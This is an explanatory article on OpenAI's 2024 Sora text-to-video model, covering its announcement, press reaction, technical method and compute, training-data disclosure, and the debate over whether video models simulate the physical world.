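# OpenAI's February 2024 Sora announcement and its reception

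## What OpenAI showed on 15 February 2024 and how the press and public reacted

Sora is a text-to-video model, a program that generates a video clip from a written description. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it on 15 February 2024 with a web page of sample clips, many of them photorealistic, and said Sora could produce videos up to a minute long. The public could not use it until OpenAI released a version that December. Until then, people outside the company judged Sora almost entirely by clips that OpenAI, or artists it had picked, chose to publish.

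Sora generates video from a text description, called a prompt, and can also take a still image or an existing video as input. OpenAI's announcement page, *Creating video from text*, describes Sora as a diffusion model. Developers of such a model add random noise to real videos and train a neural network to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. Each run starts from different noise, so the same prompt can yield a good clip on one run and a bad one on the next. Sora's network is a transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT language models. It splits its input into units and computes how each relates to the others, so a face in one frame can influence the same face many frames later.

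Text-to-video models already existed. The start-ups Runway and Pika offered them, and Google had shown its own, Lumiere, a month earlier, but their clips typically lasted only a few seconds. According to OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), earlier developers trimmed their videos to lengths such as four seconds. Quality was uneven too. In the Fortune article *AI just took another huge step*, Hetzner (2024) recalled that a clip of the actor Will Smith shovelling down pasta had gone viral only 11 months earlier as an example of how grotesque the results could be.

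### The order of events

OpenAI briefed a few journalists before the announcement. It gave MIT Technology Review four sample videos on the condition that the magazine wait until the news was public to ask outside experts for their opinions. An ordinary press embargo restricts only when a story can be published, so science reporters can consult independent researchers in confidence beforehand. Under OpenAI's terms, the magazine's first report could include what the company had told it and a reporter's impression of the four clips, but no outside expert's opinion.

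The landing page went up on Thursday 15 February, the same day Google unveiled a new version of its Gemini model. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then invited users of X to suggest prompts. "Don't hold back on the detail or difficulty!" he wrote. He posted the results over the following hours. *OpenAI's latest model takes video generation to the next level* (O'Leary, 2024) mentions dogs recording a podcast and a drone race on Mars. Another user asked for a bicycle race on the ocean with different animals as riders, filmed from a drone.

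OpenAI published Sora's technical report late on Thursday 15 February, after some of the press coverage had appeared. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had not released one, which was correct when its article appeared. AI Business' *OpenAI Debuts 'Insane Quality' Video Generation Model*, also from that Thursday, described a technical paper as "coming soon". On Friday, Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sora Is Coming for Your Video Games* quoted from the paper and said OpenAI had published it "late last night", which confirms the report's date of 15 February. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora has left AI experts either enthused or skeptical*, repeated in Fortune on 22 February that OpenAI had released no technical report, although it had been online for a week.

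### The clips

The landing page has about four dozen clips, each shown with its prompt. The prompts range from five words ("A cartoon kangaroo disco dances") to more than a hundred.

The best known of the clips shows a woman walking down a Tokyo street at night. The prompt specifies a black leather jacket, a long red dress, sunglasses, a confident walk, many pedestrians, and a damp street that mirrors the neon signs. The clip could pass for part of a music video at first sight, but Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* describes oddities that show on closer viewing. The hem of the dress moves too stiffly for cloth, and the camera glides with uncanny smoothness. When the clip cuts to a close-up, the dress has a new, splotchy pattern. A necklace is missing from some shots, the fasteners on the jacket's lapels have moved, and the jacket is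 longer.

Most of these errors are inconsistencies between shots, although OpenAI claimed on the same page that Sora could create several shots within one video and keep characters and visual style consistent across them. In its most famous sample, the woman remains recognisable, but her clothes change between shots.

Other clips get the physical setting wrong. For the prompt "two pirate ships battling each other as they sail inside a cup of coffee", Sora produced convincing ships on a rough brown sea, but *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the rim of the cup emerges from the waves. Another prompt asked for New York "submerged like Atlantis", with whales and sharks swimming through the streets. Axios' *Movie-making magic, directed by AI* (2024) described the resulting video as showing fish flying between skyscrapers above a sea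 at street level, with a few bubbles in the air. Axios called the video obviously wrong, and wilder than what the prompt had requested.

OpenAI labelled five clips as failures. In one, archaeologists dig a plastic chair out of the desert and the chair does not behave as a rigid object. In another, wolf pups appear from nowhere as the litter plays on a gravel road. A third shows a grandmother blowing out the candles on her birthday cake; News Literacy Matters, a site at the City University of New York, reported that the candles stay lit. The site also found a fault in a clip that OpenAI had not labelled as a failure, in which a horse disappears into the ground as it walks along a river.

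In February, OpenAI's passage on these problems began "The current model has weaknesses". The company softened this in a later version of the page, writing that the model "still has room for improvement".

### The reactions

Several researchers were surprised by how soon Sora came. Seven months earlier, Jeong Joon Park, who works on generative 3D modelling at the University of Michigan, had told Scientific American that photorealistic video from text alone was far off and would require a major technological leap. After the announcement, he said Sora "completely exceeded my expectations". Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, who has developed video generators himself, was "a bit surprised". Ted Underwood, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Washington Post that he had not expected such sustained and coherent video for another two to three years,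 according to Newser's summary of the report, *OpenAI Reveals Stunning Text-to-Video Model* (2024).

Park and Salakhutdinov both thought that OpenAI had used known methods with more data and computing power, rather than a new idea. If they were right, Park's forecast failed because it wrongly assumed that a leap was needed.

Reporters and online personalities often expressed admiration and alarm in the same sentence. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee called one of the samples among the most convincing AI videos he had ever seen. MrBeast, one of the most popular YouTubers, asked Altman not to make him homeless. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal wrote, perhaps only half joking, "It was nice knowing you all," and told her readers to let their grandchildren know that people had once gone out and recorded videos. Popular Science's *OpenAI's Sora pushes us one mammoth step closer towards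 the AI abyss* described AI video's shift from comical to photorealistic within a year as dangerous territory. An Ars Technica article, which Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, reposted, warned that every photorealistic video online might soon be false. Its writer had earlier coined the phrase "cultural singularity" for the moment when people can no longer tell truth from fiction in media. The headlines that Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, collected from the first days range from "Eye-Popping" in the New York Times to "terrified" at CBS News.

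The public's response is harder to measure. Lazzaro wrote that people in her TikTok feed who had never posted about technology were now posting about Sora. One, who normally shared pop culture and pottery, asked whether AI would be the downfall of society. Somebody replied "RIP reality", and another gave humans five more years. We can't tell how common this fear was from one reporter's feed, which an algorithm had fitted to her interests, but the news had clearly reached people well outside the usual audience for AI announcements. Lazzaro also pointed out that people had at first feared electricity, photography and video games, though she thought AI was different from a mirror or a camera because it distorts reality by design.

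Tyler Perry, the film producer and director, told the Hollywood Reporter on 22 February that he had halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio complex, which would have added a dozen soundstages. Fortune (2024) quoted him the next day as saying the work was "currently and indefinitely on hold because of Sora and what I'm seeing". He had heard for about a year that such tools were coming, but the demonstration changed his mind. TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio* quoted him calling it "mind-blowing" and reported that he expected many people to lose their jobs. The motive rests on Perry's own account, and a studio owner may have several reasons to put off a large building project.

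### How typical were the clips?

So it mattered a lot whether Sora usually worked as well as it did on the landing page. Axios reported within days that sceptics were accusing OpenAI of generating many clips and publishing the best. Scientific American thought this was likely.

OpenAI stated on the landing page that Sora had generated all the videos there "directly" and "without modification". It did not say how many attempts it made for each video, so the videos could be unedited and still be the best of many attempts.

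Altman's session on X comes closer to a test, because strangers wrote the prompts. It makes it unlikely that Sora worked only on a few subjects that OpenAI had found by weeks of trial and error. Hetzner went further and presented the session as proof that OpenAI had not picked its examples "out of millions of less impressive results". The session does not prove this, because Altman chose which requests to answer and nobody outside the company saw how many clips Sora made for each one. A company with enough computers can run one prompt many times at once.

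The first outsiders to make something with the model provided better evidence. On 25 March, OpenAI published work by several artists who had early access in the post *Sora* (2024). The most prominent was "Air Head", a short film by the Toronto company Shy Kids about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, explained in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) how the team of three had made it.

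The film contains about a minute and a half of Sora footage. Cederberg spoke of "hundreds of generations", each 10 to 20 seconds long, and guessed that Shy Kids had generated 300 times as much material as it used, though he warned that his maths was bad. The two figures are not quite consistent. A ratio of 300 to 1 would mean seven and a half hours of generated video, or at least 1,350 clips even at 20 seconds each. Hundreds of clips would mean a ratio between about 20 and 200 to 1.

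That ratio measures how hard it was to get a particular shot, not how often Sora failed. The team worked like documentary makers, gathering plenty of footage and cutting it to fit a voice-over, and some of what they discarded may have looked good. Cederberg also said that a request for a camera pan worked perhaps six times out of ten, which is nearer to a success rate. Walter Woodman, the film's director, said in DIYPhotography's *Sora AI isn't a 'magic trick'*, "Sora is very much a slot machine as to what you get back".

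Shy Kids had to fix the footage they kept. Sometimes the balloon was not yellow, had a face on it, or trailed a string down the character's shirt, and they corrected these faults by hand. Many clips ran at 50 to 75 per cent of normal speed, though the prompts had not specified slow motion. Sora kept the balloon in view instead of tilting up from the character's jeans to his head, so Shy Kids generated a tall image and moved the crop upwards to create the tilt. To save time, they worked at a low resolution, then enlarged everything with other software and graded the colours.

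The team's most persistent problem, already visible in the Tokyo clip, was that Sora could not make one generated shot match the next. They could only describe the clothes and the balloon in great detail each time and hope the shots matched. Even so, three people finished the film in about two weeks, and Cederberg called Sora "a very, very powerful tool".

Some journalists felt misled when they learned of all this. Tom's Guide's *Remember the ballon head Sora video* accepted that filmmakers would probably use AI video this way, but complained that OpenAI had insinuated that the clips were unedited Sora output. The current version of OpenAI's post does say that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora produced, but it doesn't mention how much they discarded.

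For "Air Head", Shy Kids worked with clips of 10 to 20 seconds rather than minute-long videos like those that had made the news in February, though early users could order clips of that length. When paying customers got Sora in December, they could generate up to 20 seconds at a time, according to Gregory (2024) in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*.

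## How Sora generates a video and what the report left out

In December, customers could generate clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had shown in February. Cost is a plausible reason, because the computing that a generator like Sora needs can rise much faster than the length of the clip. OpenAI outlined the method in its technical report but withheld the figures needed to calculate the cost, writing near the top, "Model and implementation details are not included in this report."

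### From pixels to patches

A minute of 1920x1080 video at 24 frames a second contains almost three billion pixels. That is far too many for a transformer to relate to one another, so OpenAI trained a separate network that first compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers. The network drops much of the repetition between neighbouring pixels and frames. Engineers call the compressed form latent space. Sora learns from and generates compressed videos, and a decoder, which OpenAI also trained, turns its output back into pixels.

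OpenAI wrote that the network compresses video in both space and time but didn't say by how much. It also published no measure of how closely a decoded video matches the original. If the decoder can't reproduce fine hair or small lettering, improving the rest of Sora won't make those details appear in its videos.

Sora then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. Patches play the same role in Sora as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, play in GPT. An image counts as a video with a single frame, so OpenAI could train on images and videos together. The company did not give the patch size.

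### Removing the noise

Sora removes noise from compressed videos rather than from pixels. In textbook notation, the mixture of video and noise that the network receives in training is

z_t = a_t z_0 + s_t e

where z_0 is the clean compressed video, e is an array of Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers of the same size, and t marks how far the noising has gone. The numbers a_t and s_t set the amounts of video and noise at that point. Early on, a_t is close to 1 and s_t close to 0; by the end it is the other way round. Training adjusts the network, f, to minimise

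E ‖f(z_t, t, c) − z_0‖²

Here c is the caption and f(z_t, t, c) is the network's estimate of the clean video. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over every number in the array, and E is the average over training videos, noise samples and values of t.

This is the standard textbook objective; the report omits OpenAI's own loss function. OpenAI wrote only that Sora learns to predict the original "clean" patches from noisy ones, which fits the formula. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more common variant in which the network predicts the noise e instead. Anyone who knows the mixture and either the clean patches or the noise can calculate the other, but the choice of which to predict affects how heavily training penalises errors at different noise levels, as does the schedule of a_t and s_t. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025),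 a report on an open model from the company HPC-AI Tech, specifies both: a_t is 1 − t, s_t is t, and the network predicts the difference between the video and the noise.

Sora starts from a grid of pure noise patches, laid out to fit the clip's length and shape. The network estimates the clean video, but its first estimate is poor. When training penalises squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the videos consistent with the noisy patches, which is blurry. The program therefore moves the patches only part of the way towards that estimate, and the network estimates again from the slightly cleaner result. After many such steps, the decoder produces the pixels. The prompt guides every step, but OpenAI did not say which network encodes the text, how the encoded text enters the transformer, or how many steps Sora takes.

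None of these components was new, and OpenAI credited earlier work for each. William Peebles, one of Sora's developers, had published the diffusion transformer with Saining Xie in 2023. That supports Park and Salakhutdinov's view that OpenAI had scaled up known methods, which Salakhutdinov called "a brute-force approach" in Scientific American. But they could judge only what OpenAI had disclosed, so they would have missed any undisclosed new idea in, say, the compression network.

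### What a minute of video costs

Sora's compression factors are unknown, so any patch count has to assume some. Suppose the compression network divides the video's height and width by 8 and its number of frames by 4, and each patch covers a 2x2 area of one compressed frame. These are common choices. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a study of training data for video generators, uses them as a "standard recipe" and traces them to several models from 2024. At 24 frames a second, they give the following patch counts.

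| | 4 seconds at 256x256 | 60 seconds at 1920x1080 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 96 | 1,440 |
| Compressed frames | 24 | 360 |
| Size of a compressed frame | 32x32 | 240x135 |
| Patches per compressed frame | 16x16 | 120x68 |
| Patches in total | 6,144 | 2,937,600 |

(Half of 135 is 67.5, which rounds up to 68 rows.) The longer clip lasts 15 times as long but has about 478 times as many patches, because each frame is also much larger.

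A transformer with full attention compares every patch with every other, so the work of attention grows with the square of the number of patches. The minute-long clip would need about 229,000 times as much of this work. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to the number of patches, so the total rises by less. *Open-Sora 2.0* reports that training became 40 times slower when the resolution was raised from 256 to 768 pixels. That change produces nine times as many patches, so training would have been 9 times slower if all the work grew in proportion and 81 times slower if it all grew with the square. A diffusion model also repeats the whole calculation at every denoising step. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes scaling a dense network as prohibitive once a video reaches a million patches.

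OpenAI could have handled this computation in several ways. It could have done all of it, or reduced it by compressing the video further. *Open-Sora 2.0* also tests a network that shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 32 and needs no further grouping into patches. In the example above, that would leave about 734,000 patches, a quarter as many, and cut the attention work to a sixteenth. OpenAI could also have restricted attention, so that each patch is compared with only some of the others. Or it could have built the long clips in pieces, since it wrote that Sora can either generate a whole video at once or extend an existing one. The company did not say how it produced the minute-long samples.

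These choices greatly affect how much hardware a rival would need and what a minute of video would cost a film studio. The clearest hint came a month later, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than the company's image generator DALL-E. According to Fortune (2024), she said the aim was eventually to offer it at a similar cost.

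The technical report also omits the parameter count and any absolute figure for training compute, although its main argument is that more compute makes better video. OpenAI supported this argument with clips from successive stages of training, all generated from the same starting noise and inputs. The clips visibly improve, but without a scale for the compute or a score for the quality, nobody could plot a curve and judge whether the next tenfold increase in compute would help as much.

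### Captions, prompts and original sizes

A text-to-video model learns from videos paired with descriptions, but many videos come with a poor description or none. OpenAI therefore trained a captioning model to write highly detailed descriptions and used it on every video in the training set. The company had developed this technique, called recaptioning, for DALL-E 3. OpenAI said recaptioning made Sora follow prompts more closely and improved the videos overall, but gave no figure for either effect.

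Recaptioning creates a mismatch because users tend to write short prompts, while Sora was trained on long captions. To address this, OpenAI had GPT expand each short prompt before passing it to Sora. The landing page's five-word prompt about a disco-dancing kangaroo therefore probably reached Sora as a longer text, with details that no human had requested. OpenAI published neither the expanded prompts nor the instructions it gave to GPT. The Chinese start-up Sand.ai included its instructions for the same step when it released *MAGI-2 Preview*, an open video model, in August 2026.

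OpenAI also did not publish an error rate for its captioning model, though captioning errors go directly into the training data. *Open-Sora 2.0* used a stronger captioner for its high-resolution clips because that model invented fewer details.

OpenAI also trained Sora on videos at their original length, resolution and shape, instead of following the usual practice of cutting them all to one size. For comparison, it trained a second version of the model on the same kind of data cropped to squares. That version sometimes generated videos with the subject only partly in view, while Sora framed its subjects better. Cropping a widescreen picture often cuts off part of a person near the edge, so the model learns to generate people who are only partly visible.

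This is the closest the report comes to a controlled experiment, but OpenAI showed only a few pairs of clips and did not quantify "sometimes". *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out that the company had published no quantitative results and no comparisons with previous work. In *Open-Sora 2.0*, ten professional evaluators blindly compared videos from the paper's own model and several rivals, with each model run once on each of 100 prompts. A similar test would have answered much of the suspicion in February that OpenAI was showing only its best clips.

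### Where the training videos came from

In the technical report, OpenAI did not say where Sora's training videos came from or how many videos or hours of footage it used. A spokeswoman told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that the data came "from content we've licensed, and publicly available content" (*Sora: OpenAI's spectacular new video tool has taken the world by storm*, 2024). "Publicly available content" covers anything a person can watch online, whether or not its owner agreed to its use in training.

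Some computer scientists suspected that OpenAI had used footage from video game software such as Unreal Engine to train Sora. Salakhutdinov told Scientific American that this was likely, citing the videos' unusually smooth look and some of the camera angles. The technology journalist Brian Merchant found an existing video that closely resembled one of OpenAI's samples. In both, a blue bird with a feathered crest and red eyes turns in profile in front of green leaves. Birds of one species look alike, so the matching pose and background are more suggestive than the plumage, but one pair of videos can't show that Sora copied anything.

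On 13 March, Joanna Stern asked Murati about Sora's training data in an interview for The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Made Me Crazy Videos* (2024). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure" what videos used to train Sora* (2024) reproduces the exchange. Murati said that OpenAI had used publicly available and licensed data. When asked whether that included YouTube videos, she replied, "I'm actually not sure about that." She said videos from Facebook and Instagram might be included if they were publicly available to use, but she wasn't confident. When Stern asked about Shutterstock, a stock-footage company that had a deal with OpenAI, Murati declined to go into details, but she confirmed after the interview that the licensed data included Shutterstock content.

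A chief technology officer may not know every source in a large dataset, but the Shutterstock answer shows that Murati was also holding back things she knew or could quickly find out. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, collected the reactions in *OpenAI's Lies and Half-Truths*. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and AI researcher turned activist, had posted a video of monkeys stealing hubcaps, captioned "when your data is publicly available".

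According to Fortune (2024), YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg in April that training Sora on YouTube videos would clearly violate the site's terms of service. He suggested that the reporters ask OpenAI whether it had done so.

More clues about Sora's training data appeared once people could use it. Windows Central reported that the reviewer Marques Brownlee had noticed a plant on the desk in a Sora clip that looked like the one in dozens of his own videos, though he did not know whether it was a coincidence. TechCrunch's tests produced lookalikes of well-known game streamers, including Pokimane. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Generating Videos of Real People*, Al-Sibai took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained on YouTube. The lookalikes are stronger evidence than the plant, but pictures of famous streamers circulate on many sites, so the likenesses are better evidence of who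 was in the training data than of where OpenAI got it.

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about the training data on 9 December 2024 in the *Sora System Card*, its document on the model's risks and safeguards. It divided the data into three groups. The first was public data, mostly from "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls". The second was non-public data from partners, along with datasets commissioned to fit OpenAI's needs. The third was feedback from AI trainers, red teamers (outside testers who try to provoke harmful output) and employees. Before training, the company filtered out the most explicit and violent material.

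The only partner OpenAI named was Shutterstock's Pond5. It said the partnership was for "building and delivering AI-generated images", so it is unclear how much video Pond5 supplied. The commissioned datasets could include game-engine footage, but the card does not mention any. OpenAI still did not name the datasets or give their hours of footage or proportions. The card also describes the December version of Sora, whose training data may have differed from that of the model shown in February.

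The reference to industry-standard datasets makes YouTube footage likely. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 earlier public collections of captioned video, and all but three draw on YouTube, directly or through another collection. Sora's use of YouTube footage is still an inference, since some of the 19 are newer than Sora and nobody outside OpenAI knows which datasets it chose.

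### The case for secrecy and the case against

OpenAI gave no reason in the report for leaving so much out. Olson attributed the omissions to competition with Google and Meta, and a company has an obvious reason not to give rivals the results of expensive experiments. Secrecy may also limit misuse, because the filters OpenAI can put on its own product would not cover a copy that somebody else built from published instructions. Olson wanted the company to be more open about the data but more secretive about the tool.

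These arguments are much better reasons to withhold a network's design than a list of sources. Knowing that a video came from YouTube doesn't help anyone make a deepfake, though a list of sources could support a lawsuit. By March 2024, the New York Times and authors including George R. R. Martin had already sued OpenAI over its use of their text.

People whose work may be on such a list have the strongest claim to see it. Without one, a filmmaker can't tell whether OpenAI used her videos, and so can't ask for payment or removal. Researchers also need it to check for bias. Hu and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on Western media may fail to depict other cultures' clothing and social life accurately. Outsiders can find such failures by trying prompts, but can't trace their cause without knowing the training data. Olson noted that Meta had published this kind of information in 2022,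 when it said it had trained a text-to-video model on 10.7 million Shutterstock videos and 3.3 million from YouTube.

Scientists also object that they can't reproduce Sora's results. This objection has partly weakened since February, because OpenAI's outline was enough to get others started. By December 2024, *Open-Sora* (2024) had reported reproducing key techniques from OpenAI's report and generating videos of up to 16 seconds at up to 720p. Its developers also released their training code and the model. But a different model built along the same lines can't confirm OpenAI's claims about Sora, such as how much it gained from recaptioning or from more compute.

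### What open developers have published

*Open-Sora 2.0*, published in March 2025, gave the kind of figures that OpenAI had omitted. Its developers trained the 11-billion-parameter model in three stages, on 70 million clips, then 10 million, then 5 million. They put the cost of the full run at $199,600, based on 4,160 days of graphics-processor time at $2 an hour. That covers one successful run and excludes the cost of Flux, the existing image model they started from. On VBench, an automated test of video quality, *Open-Sora 2.0* trailed OpenAI's Sora by 0.69 percentage points, compared with 4.52 for its predecessor. However, it generates at most about five seconds of video at 768x768 pixels, and its developers still expected generating a minute in a single pass to be extremely expensive.

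Sand.ai has built much larger models. *MAGI-2 Preview* has 114 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design reduces computation by using only about 6 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download the model and the code to run it, though making a ten-second clip requires eight data-centre processors. On 24 November 2026, the company announced the full *MAGI-2* (2026), which has 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It generates up to 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound. Sand.ai promised to publish open releases and a detailed technical report later.

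None of these numbers can be used to infer Sora's. An 11-billion-parameter model nearly matched Sora on a benchmark in 2025, but that doesn't mean Sora was about that size, because methods had improved in the meantime and a benchmark score measures only part of what a model can do.

Open developers can be vague about their data as well. The data section of *Open-Sora 2.0* explains in detail how the team filtered and captioned its clips, but not where they came from. *LAION-BVD*, which describes a training dataset rather than a video generator, is far more explicit. Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded 80 million videos, totalling 13.5 million hours, and report that 97.1 per cent came from YouTube. They also published the 1.3 billion web addresses they worked from. About 58 per cent of the videos have a language label. Roughly half of those are in English, 9 per cent in Spanish and 8 per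 cent in Russian, so researchers can see which languages are rare in the labelled data.

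## The claim that video models simulate the world

OpenAI trained Sora to generate videos like those in its training set. By titling its technical report *Video generation models as world simulators*, the company made the larger claim that a model trained this way on enough video begins to reproduce how the world behaves.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI first described four abilities it had seen in Sora's output. When the camera moved or turned, people and scenery shifted as they would in three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects could pass behind something, or leave the frame, and come back looking the same. (Object permanence is the psychological term for knowing that unseen things still exist.) Some actions had lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes staying on the canvas or a man leaving bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated the game's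 landscape and a player moving through it.

OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale", saying it had built no rules for objects or 3D space into Sora. It concluded that further scaling was "a promising path" towards general simulators of the physical and digital world.

The clips show that Sora could do these things some of the time, even if OpenAI picked the best ones, but not that scale alone was responsible. OpenAI published only the clips from successive stages of training, when it could have trained smaller versions of Sora on the same data and counted how often each lost track of a hidden object. Better captions may also have helped, and nobody outside the company knew how much Minecraft footage Sora had trained on. To reach its conclusion, OpenAI also had to assume that more training would remove the remaining errors.

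OpenAI admitted to several of those errors. Sora did not accurately model glass shattering, objects appeared from nowhere, and long clips lost coherence. The report lists eating as both an ability and a failure, because a bite did not always leave a mark on the food. Sora had evidently learned that bites tend to leave marks, but an engineer using it as a simulator would need them to do so every time.

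### What "world simulator" can mean

OpenAI did not define the term, and people have used it to make at least three different claims. The weakest is that the output looks physically consistent, which anyone can check by watching or measuring the videos.

A stronger claim is that the numbers the network computes while generating a clip encode physical properties of the scene, such as how far away a wall is or how fast a ball is moving, and that the network uses these numbers to produce the picture.

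In robotics and reinforcement learning, a world model usually has to predict what follows from a chosen action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives the form that this takes in Genie, an interactive video model from Google DeepMind:

z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)

Here z_t is a compressed description of the scene at time t, a_t is the action, and F is a trained network that produces the next description. A user can try different actions from the same starting point and compare the results. But F produces likely continuations learned from video, and the tutorial cautions that it is not a physical model of an environment.

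OpenAI's evidence in February 2024 was all of the weakest kind, though its claims went beyond that evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI's "Sora" lets you create video from text* reported that OpenAI wrote on its landing page that Sora "understands" how things "exist in the physical world". Futurism's *Blue Pilled* quoted a Sora research scientist as saying, "It learns about 3D geometry and consistency." Both statements are about what is inside the network. Sora controlled the player itself in the Minecraft clips, so they don't show that it could predict the results of actions. OpenAI did not show a user choosing a move and Sora generating the result.

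### Four views of Sora

Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, called Sora a data-driven physics engine rather than "a creative toy like DALLE". A conventional physics engine, like those in video games, keeps a list of objects with their positions and speeds and uses laws of motion to calculate their next positions. Fan believed that Sora had learned to do something equivalent from video alone.

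Proponents usually argue that a model can't predict how a video continues without some grasp of how things move and fall, and they point out that language models learned grammar by predicting text. Critics reply that a network with an enormous training set can predict most videos by reproducing common patterns. A model could succeed on ordinary scenes either way, so telling these explanations apart requires testing it on scenes unlike its training videos.

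Gary Marcus disagreed after a podcast host said that Sora had "learned physics, on its own". In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he wrote that Sora is at best "a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", which is different from how it works. He pointed to levitating chairs, four-legged ants, and basketballs that passed through the rim and exploded. In his view, whenever a plausible sequence of images conflicts with physics, Sora produces the images anyway, because it represents pixels rather than objects that physical laws could apply to.

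Marcus's examples are good evidence that Sora's output is physically unreliable, but weaker evidence about its internal workings, which he had not examined. A network that represents objects crudely could still fail to track them, and a crude representation would also explain why objects in Sora's videos often persisted while hidden from view.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that realistic video does not show that a system understands the physical world. He also called pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for training a world model for recognition or planning, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. A language model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but the possible continuations of a video can't be listed in this way. For example, the leaves of a tree can move in countless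 ways, almost none of which a robot needs to know about to walk past it.

Meta released V-JEPA, LeCun's alternative, on 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI announced Sora. Developers hide large parts of a video and train the model to predict an abstract description of what is missing (Meta, *V-JEPA*, 2024). The model can leave out unpredictable detail, which Meta said made training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient. V-JEPA could distinguish a person putting down a pen from one pretending to.

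Sora works on compressed video rather than raw pixels, but its decoder has to restore the whole picture. The compressed version must therefore keep much of the detail that LeCun considers wasteful to predict, so his objection about wasted computation still applies. However, Meta did not yet have the evidence to support his prediction that the approach was "doomed to failure". Its V-JEPA model handled clips of up to about ten seconds, and Meta described planning as future work.

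The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that Sora's videos alone can't show what it represents internally. Correct shadows might come from an internal 3D layout or from learned associations between shapes and shadows. To find out which, researchers would need to look inside the network. They could train a small program, called a probe, to read the depth of each surface from the network's intermediate numbers, then change those numbers and see whether the video changes to match. OpenAI did not release Sora's network, so outsiders could not do this.

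Testing a network at speeds it has never encountered can help show whether it has learned a law of motion or memorised examples, because only a network that has learned the law should predict the motion correctly.

### Rebuilding 3D scenes from the demo clips

Within weeks, *Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's claim of 3D consistency. The researchers, from Nankai University, ByteDance and Wuhan University, tried to reconstruct scenes in 3D from clips on OpenAI's website. For comparison, they gave the first frame and prompt of each clip to two rival models, Runway's Gen-2 and Pika.

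The measurement uses the fact that if two pictures show the same rigid scene from different positions, a point in one must lie on a particular line in the other. In symbols, x′ᵀFx = 0, where x and x′ are the point's positions in the two pictures and F is a 3×3 matrix that depends on the cameras. Li and colleagues used software to match points between pairs of frames, found the matrix that fitted best, and counted how many matches satisfied this equation.

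Across six scenes, 62 to 78 per cent of Sora's matches between frames were geometrically consistent, compared with 10 to 40 per cent for Gen-2 and 5 to 30 per cent for Pika. Sora's share fell slowly as the frames got further apart, while the shares for the other two fell sharply.

This is solid evidence for consistent output. The gap is large, though probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues compared clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish with fresh output from rival models. They also wrongly treated geometry as a proxy for physics in general. Most of the scenes were places such as Santorini and an art museum, where a camera moves past things that mostly stand still. A model could render these scenes correctly without being able to predict what happens when a glass falls.

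### Teaching a model the motion of a ball

Researchers from ByteDance and academia tested the scaling argument directly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). They modelled their diffusion transformers on Sora's design and trained them on simulated 2D videos of moving shapes, so they knew exactly which laws governed each video and what each model had seen.

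In the simplest task, a ball crossed the screen at constant speed. The model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured error as the average difference between the ball's velocity in the generated video and its true velocity. After training on 3 million videos, their 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012 on new videos within the range of speeds and sizes used in training. The measuring method had an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427.

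More data and larger models reduced the error inside the training range but did not consistently reduce the error outside it. With a mid-sized model, the error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better.

The mistakes suggest that the models may have been copying the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model shown a slow ball sometimes made it reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a square. In all 1,400 tests that set colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape.

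Scaling worked much better when the test required new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulated world, objects of eight kinds fell and collided, four kinds at a time. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the model's test videos physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24 per cent. Training sets with more combinations also had more videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and volume, but Kang and colleagues thought variety mattered most.

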